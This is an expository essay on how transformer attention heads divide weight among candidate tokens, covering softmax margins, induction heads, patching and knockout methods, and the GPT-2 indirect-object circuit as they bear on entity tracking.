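# How attention heads divide their weight among candidate tokens, and what this explains about entity tracking

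## How an attention head divides its weight among candidates

Entity tracking is the task of telling apart the people and things mentioned in a text and remembering what has been said about each. For example, to answer "What does Bob love?" after "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam", a model has to choose jam over pie. Large language models have to do this in almost any conversation or document that mentions more than one entity. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are neural networks that predict text one piece at a time. Only a transformer's attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another.

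An attention head gives each position a share of a fixed total of attention weight and copies a mixture in those proportions, rather than selecting one earlier word. When several earlier words are candidates for the answer, the head may split its weight so that none of them gets most of it. Split attention could explain why a model confuses Ann with Bob, depending on the arithmetic inside the head, what the head copies, and what the rest of the network does with the copy.

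### From tokens to logits

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token position has a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their output to the stream. A feed-forward block (the MLP) then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token that could come next, and converts those scores into probabilities.

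To do its work, a head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices and gets three vectors. The query, at the current position, encodes what kind of token would be a match. The key, at each earlier position, encodes what that position offers as a match, and the value is what the head copies from there if the match is good. The score of position i is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the key's length D:

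sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √D

A function known as the softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

output = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

The sums run over the current position and all earlier ones. A final matrix writes the result into the residual stream at the current position.

The weights from one position always add up to 1, and the exponential in the softmax never reaches zero, so every visible token gets some weight. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) point out in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* that giving weight to irrelevant tokens leaves less for the relevant ones. They replaced the softmax with a function that can give a weight of exactly zero, and let each head learn how sparse its weights should be. Translation quality rose slightly on all four datasets they tested, from 26.02 to 26.93 BLEU for English to German and by less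 than 0.2 points on the other three. Many heads still spread their weight over nearly all the tokens, even though they could have given some of them zero, so a broad spread is not in itself a fault.

### The margin and the number of rivals

How much weight the best candidate gets depends on its lead and on how many others there are. Suppose that one of n candidates has a score higher than all the others by the same margin d. If the rivals' score is s, the softmax gives the leader

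exp(s + d) / (exp(s + d) + (n − 1) exp(s)),

and since exp(s) cancels, its weight is

w = e^d / (e^d + n − 1).

Setting w to 0.9 and solving for d gives the margin that a head needs for near-certainty, d = ln(9(n − 1)).

| Candidates (n) | Weight of the leader at d = 3 | Margin needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 6.8 |

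A margin of 3 gives the leader nearly all the weight between two candidates, about half among twenty, and about a sixth among a hundred. Its weight is always about 20 times that of any single rival, because e³ is about 20, but its share of the total falls as rivals are added. To keep that share constant, the margin needs to grow by only about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in rivals, which a head can manage if training has given it room to raise its scores. If the margins stay bounded, the largest softmax weight provably shrinks towards zero as the number of candidates grows.

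Real rivals have unequal scores, so if d is the lead over the closest one, the formula gives a minimum and the true weight is higher. The formula also leaves out tokens that are not candidates. Many heads put a disproportionate share of their weight on the first few tokens of the text, whatever those tokens are, a pattern known as the attention sink. For example, a head might put 0.90 on the first token, 0.08 on Bob and 0.02 on Ann. Neither name has much weight, but Bob gets four fifths of the weight on the names, so the head still favors Bob over Ann.

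### Weight on a position is not support for an answer

A head's queries and keys determine how much weight it gives each token, while its value and output matrices determine what it copies from those tokens and how that changes the logits. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. In the small models they studied, once a source token's weight is fixed, its effect on the output depends only on that token.

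Suppose that in "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam, Cy loves jam", a head gives a weight of 0.4 to "pie" and 0.3 to each "jam". If the head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to, it raises "jam" more than "pie", because the two weights on "jam" add up to 0.6. A plot of the weights by position would still show the highest weight on "pie".

The size of the head's output matters just as much. Here, output scale means the number of logits a head adds per unit of weight. If two positions with different tokens have weights of 0.55 and 0.45, a scale of 20 turns the gap of 0.1 into a difference of 2 logits. Probabilities depend on the exponential of the logits, so the first token becomes e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the second. With only these two candidates, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. At a scale of 2, the first token would be only 1.2 times as probable. The same nearly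 even split of weight can therefore lead to a clear prediction or a nearly even one, and a plot of the weights doesn't show which.

The same sum can be run on the table. Let each candidate hold a different token, and keep the margin at 3 and the output scale at 20. Among twenty candidates the leader's weight of 0.51 is 0.49 above each rival's, which makes a difference of nearly 10 logits and a probability above 0.99. Among a hundred the lead is 0.16, or 3.2 logits, and the probability drops to about 0.2. Between those two sizes a harmless spread has become a harmful one. (The scale of 20 is only an illustration. Other heads add their own contributions, and later layers can strengthen or cancel them.)

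Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, measured how much a token's weight and its contribution differ in practice. They define a token's contribution as its weight times the length of its value vector. At every head of a model, they kept only the N highest-ranked tokens, ranked by either weight or contribution, and estimated the smallest N that left the model's predictions nearly intact. Ranking by contribution clearly lowered this N for Llama-2-7B. The two rankings gave similar estimates for most of the other models, so weight is often a fair guide to the size of a contribution. But weight does not indicate a contribution's direction, and contributions that point in opposite directions cancel.

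Entity tracking is further complicated because a position can hold more than its own token, since earlier heads and MLPs have added information to it by the middle layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, translated the residual stream at the last token of a subject into the vocabulary items it most resembles. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the list included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Across subjects, close to half of the top 50 items in the later layers also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. Weight on the token "Bob" may therefore support "jam", and an analyst who counts only the weight on "jam" will miss that support.

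### Four reasons why no candidate dominates

When a head spreads its weight over the candidates, the attention plot does not show why. There are at least four possible causes, and each produces different results in an experiment.

The head may give the candidates equal scores because the query lacks the information to tell them apart. If the text doesn't make clear whether "she" is Ann or Eve, we should expect no margin between their scores. Making the text unambiguous should then produce a margin, since the two names have distinct keys.

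Too many competitors can also be the problem, even when the margin is sound, as in the lower rows of the table. The remedy to try in that case is a shorter list of candidates. Mudarisov and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of added competitors. They took questions that one supporting fact answers, kept the fact fixed, and added up to about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. In the four models tested, the fact's tokens moved down the attention ranking and received less total weight. This happened because there were many more background tokens, even though each became less likely to outrank a token of the fact. In their model of the process, if K of L tokens are useful and each competitor has probability p of beating the weakest useful one, a head must keep K + (L − K)p tokens on average to retain all the useful ones. With K = 5 and p = 0.01, that is about 6 tokens out of 100 and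 about 45 out of 4,000.

Two candidates may also have overlapping internal codes. The margin between their scores is the dot product of the query with the difference between their keys, divided by √D. If the keys are nearly identical, no query of ordinary length can produce a large margin, however clear the question. Replacing one of the two with a less similar candidate would widen the margin, but removing other candidates would not. Measuring how close the keys are would show whether this is the problem.

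Finally, the split may come from averaging over heads. If one head puts 0.95 of its weight on Ann and another puts 0.95 on Bob, the average is evenly divided even though neither head is. Whole mechanisms can also favor different candidates, for instance when one uses a name and another uses position in a list. To detect this, a researcher has to examine the heads one by one and intervene on them separately.

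More than one of these possibilities may hold at once. For example, a long list of similar names contains many competing candidates, and their codes probably overlap.

### Methods of intervention

Activation patching is the most common way to find out which components matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of a model. The first run uses a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the internal activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but puts back one stored activation, such as the output of a single head. If the model answers "Paris" again, that activation carries part of what distinguishes the prompts. The paper recommends measuring the difference between the logits of the two answers, scaled so that 0 is the corrupted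 result and 1 is the clean one. This measure also detects components that work against the right answer, which probability can miss. Results depend on how the prompt is corrupted. In GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping in another subject did.

The direction of the patch also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the model needs it. If either of two heads can supply the answer, breaking only one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time this second way will miss both. Some models also have backup heads that become active only when a main head fails. Researchers found such backups for name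 mover heads, which copy a name from earlier in a sentence. In one case Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 0.7 of the loss, so breaking a head can have a small effect even if that head normally plays a large role.

Path patching tests a connection between components rather than a whole component. An ordinary patch on a head changes everything downstream of it. In path patching, the researcher lets the changed activation reach only one chosen target, such as the query of a later head, and everything else gets the original. This can show whether a head writes directly to the logits or controls where another head attends. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to sets of paths and added a score for how much of a behaviour a proposed set explains. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the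 current token and copy what followed it. The standard minimal account of these heads explained only 28.2% of the behaviour in a two-layer model, and a broader set of paths explained 48.6%.

An interchange intervention is the same operation as activation patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda treat the two names as synonyms. Researchers tend to say "interchange intervention" when they choose two inputs so that rival hypotheses predict different answers. For example, the base input might be "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam, Cy loves tea. What does Cy love?" and the source input "Dan loves ham, Ann loves figs, Eve loves rice. What does Ann love?" Researchers then copy the activation at the end of the source question into the base run. If the activation encodes "the second in the list", the answer becomes "jam". If it encodes the name Ann, the answer becomes "pie". An answer of "figs" would mean that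 the activation already held the source's answer, and "tea" would mean that it played no part.

Attention knockout tests whether information has to travel along a particular route. Geva and colleagues set the score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, in all heads of several neighbouring layers, so that the later position can't attend to the earlier one in those layers. They used prompts that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". When they blocked the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. A null result is harder to interpret, because a third token may have picked up the information in an earlier layer. A drop in probability still needs controls, since any damage to those layers might cause one. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) provides a useful comparison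 by blocking several other kinds of connections in the same layers.

A blocked token also leaves the softmax, and its weight is redistributed among the remaining tokens. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows that masking a score inside the softmax is equivalent to dividing the surviving weights by their sum. If one "jam" in the earlier example is blocked, the remaining weights of 0.4 and 0.3 become 0.57 and 0.43. "Pie" now wins, partly because "jam" lost a position and partly because "pie" gained weight. Mudarisov and colleagues give a general rule for how much a knockout changes the head's output. If M is the share of weight that survives, and μR and μK are the average values of the removed and kept tokens, the change is (1 − M)(μR − μK) in size. Deletion without rescaling changes the output by (1 − M)μR. A knockout therefore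 has little effect when the removed and kept tokens have similar average values, even if the removed tokens had most of the weight.

One alternative to blocking a token's score is to set its value to zero and leave the weights alone. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares the two operations on the first token in a model that produces robot actions. Blocking the score changed the attention layer's output more on average, but it changed the final action less in all 15 starting situations. Later layers can evidently reverse which operation has the larger effect, so reports of knockout results should state which one was used.

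### The dispute over attention as explanation

Because attention weights are easy to plot, researchers long presented them as a record of what a model had used. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation*. Across a range of language tasks, they found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which track how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input. They also found very different weights that left the prediction the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the model had not computed these alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had set each weight independently of the parameters that normally produce it. They also argued that the existence of another explanation does not refute the first.

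The objection is a good one against the strongest reading of the 2019 result, but it does not show that the attention plot explains the model's answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to a human) from faithfulness (whether it matches what the model does). Attention weight on "Bob" before the answer "jam" is a plausible explanation, but only a change to the model can show that it is faithful.

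Such changes have given mixed results. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of several small models. Average attention to those tokens rose by 16 to 24%, but the predictions of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter LLaMA did not measurably change. This is weaker evidence against attention's role in prediction than it seems, because Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results come from distances of 40 to 90. Raising scores uniformly in all heads is also a poor test of the few that might matter for a given choice.

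*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) examined individual attention heads in a model that had to choose diagnosis codes for hospital patients from a list of 5,651. One head put 0.33 of its weight on earlier mentions of a similar, competing code, compared with 0.02 for random heads. Blocking those mentions removed the head's entire effect on the choice, while blocking matched tokens elsewhere removed none of it. All of the head's measurable influence therefore came from a third of its weight, which could not have been determined from the weights alone. Replacing the earlier mention in the text weakened the model's preference for its chosen code, with no detectable difference between using a filler and using another code. The head depends on that position, but it is still unclear whether it uses the identity of the code there.

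## A repeated token with several past continuations

When a token appears for the second time, whatever followed it the first time is a good guess at what comes next. After a story has introduced "Aunt Sally", the next "Aunt" will probably be followed by "Sally" again. Induction heads, perhaps the best understood attention heads in language models, make this guess by copying the earlier continuation. The guess is harder if the story has also introduced "Aunt Rose", because "Aunt" then has two past continuations.

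### The induction circuit

An induction head at the second "Aunt" has to attend to "Sally", but the token "Sally" alone doesn't show that it came after "Aunt". A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds this information by attending one token back at every position and copying what it finds into the residual stream. The "Sally" position then also encodes that it follows "Aunt". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Aunt" matches this information, so the head puts its weight on "Sally" and raises that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues described the circuit in two-layer models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that researchers now use and also examined much larger models. In those with 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads were in the first half of the network.

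*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes a second way to build the circuit. The first head attends to the earlier "Aunt" and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it. With several earlier "Aunts", the first head would mix their positions, so the split would arise one layer earlier.

A head counts as an induction head if it has a high prefix-matching score and a positive copying score. Researchers feed the model a sequence of random tokens twice, so that repetition is the only pattern it can use. The prefix-matching score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the average weight that a head gives, during the second pass, to the token that followed the current one in the first pass. The copying score measures whether attending to a token raises that token's own logit, and in Li and colleagues'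 version it runs from −1 to 1.

Few heads score high on both measures. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured the two scores for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and set each threshold at the 95th percentile, so about 51 heads passed each one. Only seven passed both. Even a strong induction head's attention is somewhat imprecise. In GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues found that the head with the highest matching score also favored the neighbors of the earlier occurrence over tokens four or more places away.

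In a repeated random sequence, each token has essentially one past continuation, so a high score shows that a head can find a match but not what it does when there are several matches.

### Counting continuations

In the sequence "A B … A B … A C … A", three positions are marked "comes after A", two holding B and one holding C. Because the marks are the same, the positions get equal scores, and each receives a third of the weight if we ignore what goes to other tokens. The head therefore copies B and C in a two-to-one ratio, matching how often each followed A.

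Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, worked out what this does to the logits of a two-layer transformer. When both heads in the circuit are sharp, the logit of a token v after A is approximately

logit(v) ≈ log p(v | A) + τ · f(v) / Σ f(v′)

Here p(v | A) is the probability, learned in training, that v follows A, f(v) is the number of times v has followed A in the current text, and τ is the head's output scale. The positions of the earlier occurrences do not affect the result. If B and C are equally likely from training, B leads by τ/3. At a large output scale, the model can therefore give B a probability close to 1 even though no single occurrence has more than a third of the weight.

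A split can still do harm, because B and C share the fixed total τ, and both may end up with lower logits than another token. Suppose τ = 6, B and C each have a log-probability of −5 from training, and D, which has never followed A in this text, has one of −1. If only B has followed A, its logit is −5 + 6 = 1, which is higher than D's −1. If B and C have followed A equally often, each has a logit of −5 + 3 = −2, so the split makes the model favor D over the tokens that followed A in the text.

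Wang and Sato tested their formula on a two-layer model trained on pairs of capitals and countries. They generated 1,000 prompts in which a capital appeared several times with one partner, then several times with another, and then alone. The model had learned neither pairing in training. As the first partner's count rose, the model predicted it more often, and the preference reversed where the two counts were nearly equal. Answers from training were more common at equal counts, as we would expect from the example with D. But they were also more common when one partner had almost all the occurrences, which the formula does not explain.

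Splitting weight by frequency is the right policy for some kinds of text. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, trained transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the last k tokens fix the probabilities of the next one. If each context has its own independent set of probabilities, the best prediction is

P(v) = (N(v) + α) / (N + α|V|),

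where N(v) counts how often v followed this context, N is the total of those counts, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and α is a constant that keeps unseen tokens possible. With B seen twice, C once, α = 1 and a vocabulary of three, the answer is 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for the third token. A head that put everything on B would predict worse. The constant α can come from a fixed amount of attention to the beginning-of-sequence token, so weight on that token need not be wasted.

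Entity tracking is different because only one of the two aunts is about to be named, and she may not be the one mentioned more often. To favor the right name, a head needs a basis for scoring some occurrences of "Aunt" above others.

### Longer matches

The words before "Aunt" are one such reason. If the text has "dear Aunt Sally" and "poor Aunt Rose", a new "poor Aunt" points to Rose. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can use this kind of evidence. It compares the k tokens before each candidate with the last k tokens of the text. A match at position r adds βᵣ to the candidate's score, and the candidate's weight is proportional to the exponential of its total score. The matching positions need not be adjacent. When the β values are very large, only full matches count. At moderate values, partial matches keep some weight, which helps when a long context has never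 occurred before.

Each extra place needs its own head in the first layer of this construction. Results from trained models fit this. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), attention-only models with three heads per layer learned to use single-token frequencies, then pairs, then triples, with long plateaus in between. Models with one head per layer got no further than pairs. Larger models may not learn longer matches fully either. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) added hand-built heads for longer matches to a transformer with about 340 million parameters and lowered its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 6.7%.

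The preceding token that matters can also differ from one text to the next. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) constructs a three-layer circuit that identifies the relevant token from the text itself, and proves that the circuit's predictions converge to the maximum-likelihood solution as the text gets longer.

The sequence "X A B … X A B … Y A C … Y A" shows how much an extra matching token helps. B has followed A twice, but only C has followed "Y A". If the match on Y multiplies an occurrence's weight by r, C gets r/(r + 2) of the total weight on the three candidates (two Bs and one C). C gets the same weight as the two Bs combined when r = 2, and more when r is higher.

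Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, provides a rough value of r for a real model. Oskin recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B over 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels. A token that followed a one-token match got 1.71 times the head's average weight at that distance. For a two-token match the figure was 3.80, and for three or more it was 4.6. The second matching token thus multiplies the weight by about 2.2, which would give C 0.53 in the example, barely more than half. One specialized head in layer 18 went from 20.7 times the average to 176.3, a factor of 8.5, which would give C 0.81. (These are averages over many positions, not comparisons of rivals at the same position, so they only indicate the size of the effect.)

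Oskin describes this as the exponential weighting that D'Angelo and colleagues found. The match is only approximate after the second token, since a third token raises the pooled figure by only about 20%. In five of the 13 heads that Oskin lists individually, the third token lowers the weight. This is consistent with the theory if β is much smaller for tokens further back.

The same census suggests that induction is a small part of attention in ordinary prose. Attention sinks took 60% of all weight. Of the rest, 1.7% went to the token after the last occurrence of the current token, and another 1.7% to a similar target matched on a mid-layer state instead of the token itself. But Oskin counted only the token after the last occurrence as an induction target. If a head divides its weight among the tokens that followed five occurrences, the weight on the older four is counted in other categories,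 such as distant content words, which took 18.4%. The 1.7% is therefore a lower bound on this kind of copying.

### The most recent occurrence

A reader might expect a head to prefer the latest occurrence of a token, but the basic circuit has no such preference. In Wang and Sato's formula for sharp heads, position has no effect at all. They also analyzed a weaker previous-token head, which leaks some of its weight to other earlier tokens. The more tokens there are, the more it leaks, so marks written later in the text are fainter. The later continuation has one advantage, because its previous-token head leaks a little weight to the first A as well. If B comes after A at position t₁ and C comes after A at a later position t₂, C gets the higher logit only when

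t₂ − t₁ < (t₁ + e − 1) / e.

With B at position 100, C has to come within 37 tokens. At any greater distance, the older continuation wins.

Oskin used the same novels to test how useful recency is. Sixteen "reader heads" in the middle and later layers attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and Mistral often predicts whatever followed the occurrence they attend to. Oskin compared copying from that occurrence with copying from one picked by a simpler rule. The table gives the gain over a fixed forecaster based on the words alone, in percentage points of agreement with Mistral's top prediction. Each of the two columns reports a test on the half of the novels not used to choose the heads.

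| Occurrence copied from | Gain, first test | Gain, second test |
|---|---|---|
| The one the reader heads attend to | 1.56 | 1.60 |
| The latest | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The one with the most frequent continuation | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| A random one | 0.30 | 0.49 |

Choosing the latest occurrence works better than choosing the most frequent continuation, but it gives less than half of the reader heads' gain. Choosing the occurrence with the longest matching context works better still. That rule and three similar ones gained between 0.83 and 0.96 points. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads' rule made a prediction, the heads were right and the longest-context rule was wrong. In those cases, the occurrence the heads chose usually shared no preceding token with the current text, and it was the latest one only 35 to 40% of the time. For instance, the heads completed "to pay the" with "coach" by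 attending to "to tell the coach" in the preceding scene. The heads' attention predicts Mistral's output, but Oskin disabled none of the heads, so how far their attention causes that output remains unknown.

### Matches on meaning

Something other than shared wording must have led the heads to the coach. In *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval module that searches the earlier text both for exact matches and for passages that a neural network rates as similar. The module improved next-token prediction by up to 25 percentage points over other interpretable models. This shows that inexact matches are useful, but because the module was engineered, it does not show what heads learn by themselves.

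In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to look for learned heads that copy meanings in four models with about seven or eight billion parameters. To find token-copying heads, they copied one head's output from a prompt with a repeated random sequence into a corrupted prompt without the repetition, and measured how much the next token's probability rose. To find concept-copying heads, they used multi-token names and words and measured the second token's probability instead. For example, "waxwing" is split into "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head raises the probability of "ax" before the model has produced "w", it probably carries the whole word. Few heads ranked near the top for both kinds of copying.

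Token heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept heads attend to the end of the word, where the model has gathered the word's meaning. Averaging attention over both kinds would show weight divided between "w" and "wing" even though all the heads support the same word.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the top heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages. The models had to copy or translate lists of ten words, with 1,024 prompts per task. Without token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate. Without concept heads, it got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, but copied nonsense as well as before. With either kind disabled, it could still copy ordinary English words, since both routes can do this. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. The separation was less clear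 in Pythia-6.9B.

The meaning of the surrounding text can also affect which continuation of an ambiguous token a head attends to. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 16 sentences, each in two orders, where only the earlier context showed which continuation was right. One sentence mentions both Bad Tölz and Bad Homburg, so "Bad" alone does not show which town comes next. Some induction heads attended to the correct continuation, and others showed no preference.

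### The repeated country

*France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) studies a sentence where the right continuation is a word that has already appeared. Suppose Mia will move to France or Spain for work, or to Germany or France for love. It then sounds natural to say she will move to "France or Spain or Germany or France", even though the last word adds no new country. The same repetition sounds odd after a plain list that also names one country twice.

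Of the 119 people who saw the structured version first, 72.3% completed the sentence with the repeated item, compared with 28.2% of 117 people after a plain list. Boguraev and colleagues ran the same comparison on 12 language models, with 100 items in each of eight word orders and 100 plain lists. Most models repeated the item only in the structured version. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, tended to repeat the most recent noun after a plain list.

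They explain this in two steps. First, the model binds each "France" to its own context, so the two tokens have different internal codes. To test this, they copied the residual stream from one "France" or the other into a later, ambiguous "France". This raised the probability of the copied token's ending, which is good causal evidence of binding. Second, induction heads use those codes to find the right occurrence. In Llama-2-7B, the nine heads most important for copying attended strongly to the second "France" in the structured version but not after the plain list.

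The evidence for the second step is weaker, because a two-token match would produce the same attention. "Germany or" has occurred once before in the structured sentence, with "France" after it, and the plain list does not contain "or". The word-order results are also consistent with a two-token match. When the first sentence has "France or Germany" instead, the heads attend to the repeated item much less and the models repeat it less often. Word order had no significant effect on the human answers. The models clearly have a code that could separate the two Frances, but none of these tests shows that the induction heads depend on it.

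### What a head matches on

A direct way to settle such questions is to break the attention score into parts. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, first describe the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. A feature is a direction that becomes active for a recognizable property, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". If the current position contains features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and an earlier position contains features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, the head's score is

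s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W gⱼ),

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features miss. W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term in the sum shows how much one pair of features contributes to the match.

They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku on a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at "Aunt". The heads that copied "Sally" attended to it both because it was a name and because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. They then turned down the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention scores. Haiku stopped copying and predicted other typical aunt names. This is stronger evidence than an attention plot because the intervention changed only the reason for attending to "Sally", not the information copied from it. They had to intervene on 3 to 10% of all heads because others compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining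 heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

In a prompt about Aunt Mary Sue, two matches contributed independently to the attention score. The token "Mary" matched the feature "token after Mary", and the aunt-and-uncle features matched each other. Because these contributions add up, either a longer context or a shared meaning can break a tie between candidate tokens by widening the gap between their scores.

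However, each prompt had only one aunt, so Kamath and colleagues leave open whether the heads would attend more to the more recent of two. Their method also explains the score at one position, but not how positions compete with each other.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) also studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a tool for browsing a head's behavior over a wide range of text. Early induction heads mostly matched exact tokens, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely. In a poem, one head at the end of "gleam" attended to the line break after "dream" because the two words share a vowel sound. It then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". Loose matching can therefore create a tie as well as break one, since after "Aunt" such a head may also treat an uncle's name as a candidate.

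The usual scores miss loose matches because they count only repeated tokens. They can also misrepresent a head that does several jobs. One early head in Haiku joined the two halves of a year such as 1776, joined the parts of long words, and linked each line break to the previous one. Its internal activity formed a separate cluster for each job. Oskin found a similar mixture in Mistral-7B, where the most common operation in the median head accounted for only 23% of its non-sink weight.

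Some heads give the most weight to the candidate that doesn't fit. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in the same country when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, one head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head gave 0.87 of its weight from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a". Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced this to 0.08. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", and the later head was responding to that information.

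## Two names competing for one blank

The unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has two candidates for its next word, "Mary" and "John", and nearly every reader will choose "Mary". John is the subject of the last clause and Mary is its indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Both names are plausible because both people are already in the story, but John's name appears twice, which distinguishes it from Mary's.

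Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small makes this choice. OpenAI released the model in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each and is far smaller than current systems. The study is old now, but researchers still test new methods on the same task, so several later papers have checked some of its findings.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, Mary's logit minus John's. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John, and Mary had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Mary's probability averaged only 49%, since many words other than the two names can follow "to".

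### From the repeated name to the answer

A simple rule solves the task: list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads carry out this rule. They found the heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, using replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. These sentences keep the grammar but have no repeated name.

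The table lists the main heads. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.

| Type of head | Main examples | Attends from → to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | records where the first "John" is |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after first "John" → first "John" | marks that token as following "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" → token after first "John" | also records where the first "John" is |
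| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" → second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" → "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" → "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |

The process starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and induction heads attend to the token after it, "went". An induction head would normally help to predict "went", but here the later heads use its output to locate the first "John" and to recognize that the name is a repeat. Wang and colleagues did not work out how an induction head comes to supply a position.

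The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend from the final "to" to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. They copy the pointer into the last position, where it becomes part of the name movers' query and lowers the scores of both mentions of John. The name movers then put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary", leaving at most 0.41 for the two "John" tokens and the rest of the sentence together.

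To check that the name movers copy the names they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it gave all its weight to a single name. That name's logit was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Across 500 sentences, the weight a name mover gave a name also had a correlation above 0.81 with how much the head added to that name's logit, so for these heads attention weight is a good guide to how strongly they support an answer.

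### Removing and reversing S-inhibition

If the query at "to" did not encode which name to avoid, little would make the name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, and attention weight moved from "Mary" to the first "John".

They also removed the S-inhibition heads while running the circuit on its own, with every head outside it replaced by its average activation. The logit difference fell from about 3.1 in the intact circuit to 0.24 without the four S-inhibition heads, which makes Mary only 1.3 times as probable as John. With any one of the four left in place, it was between 0.43 and 1.01. Removing these heads doesn't affect the name movers' ability to copy, so the result is good causal evidence that attention can split when the query lacks the information to tell two candidates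 apart.

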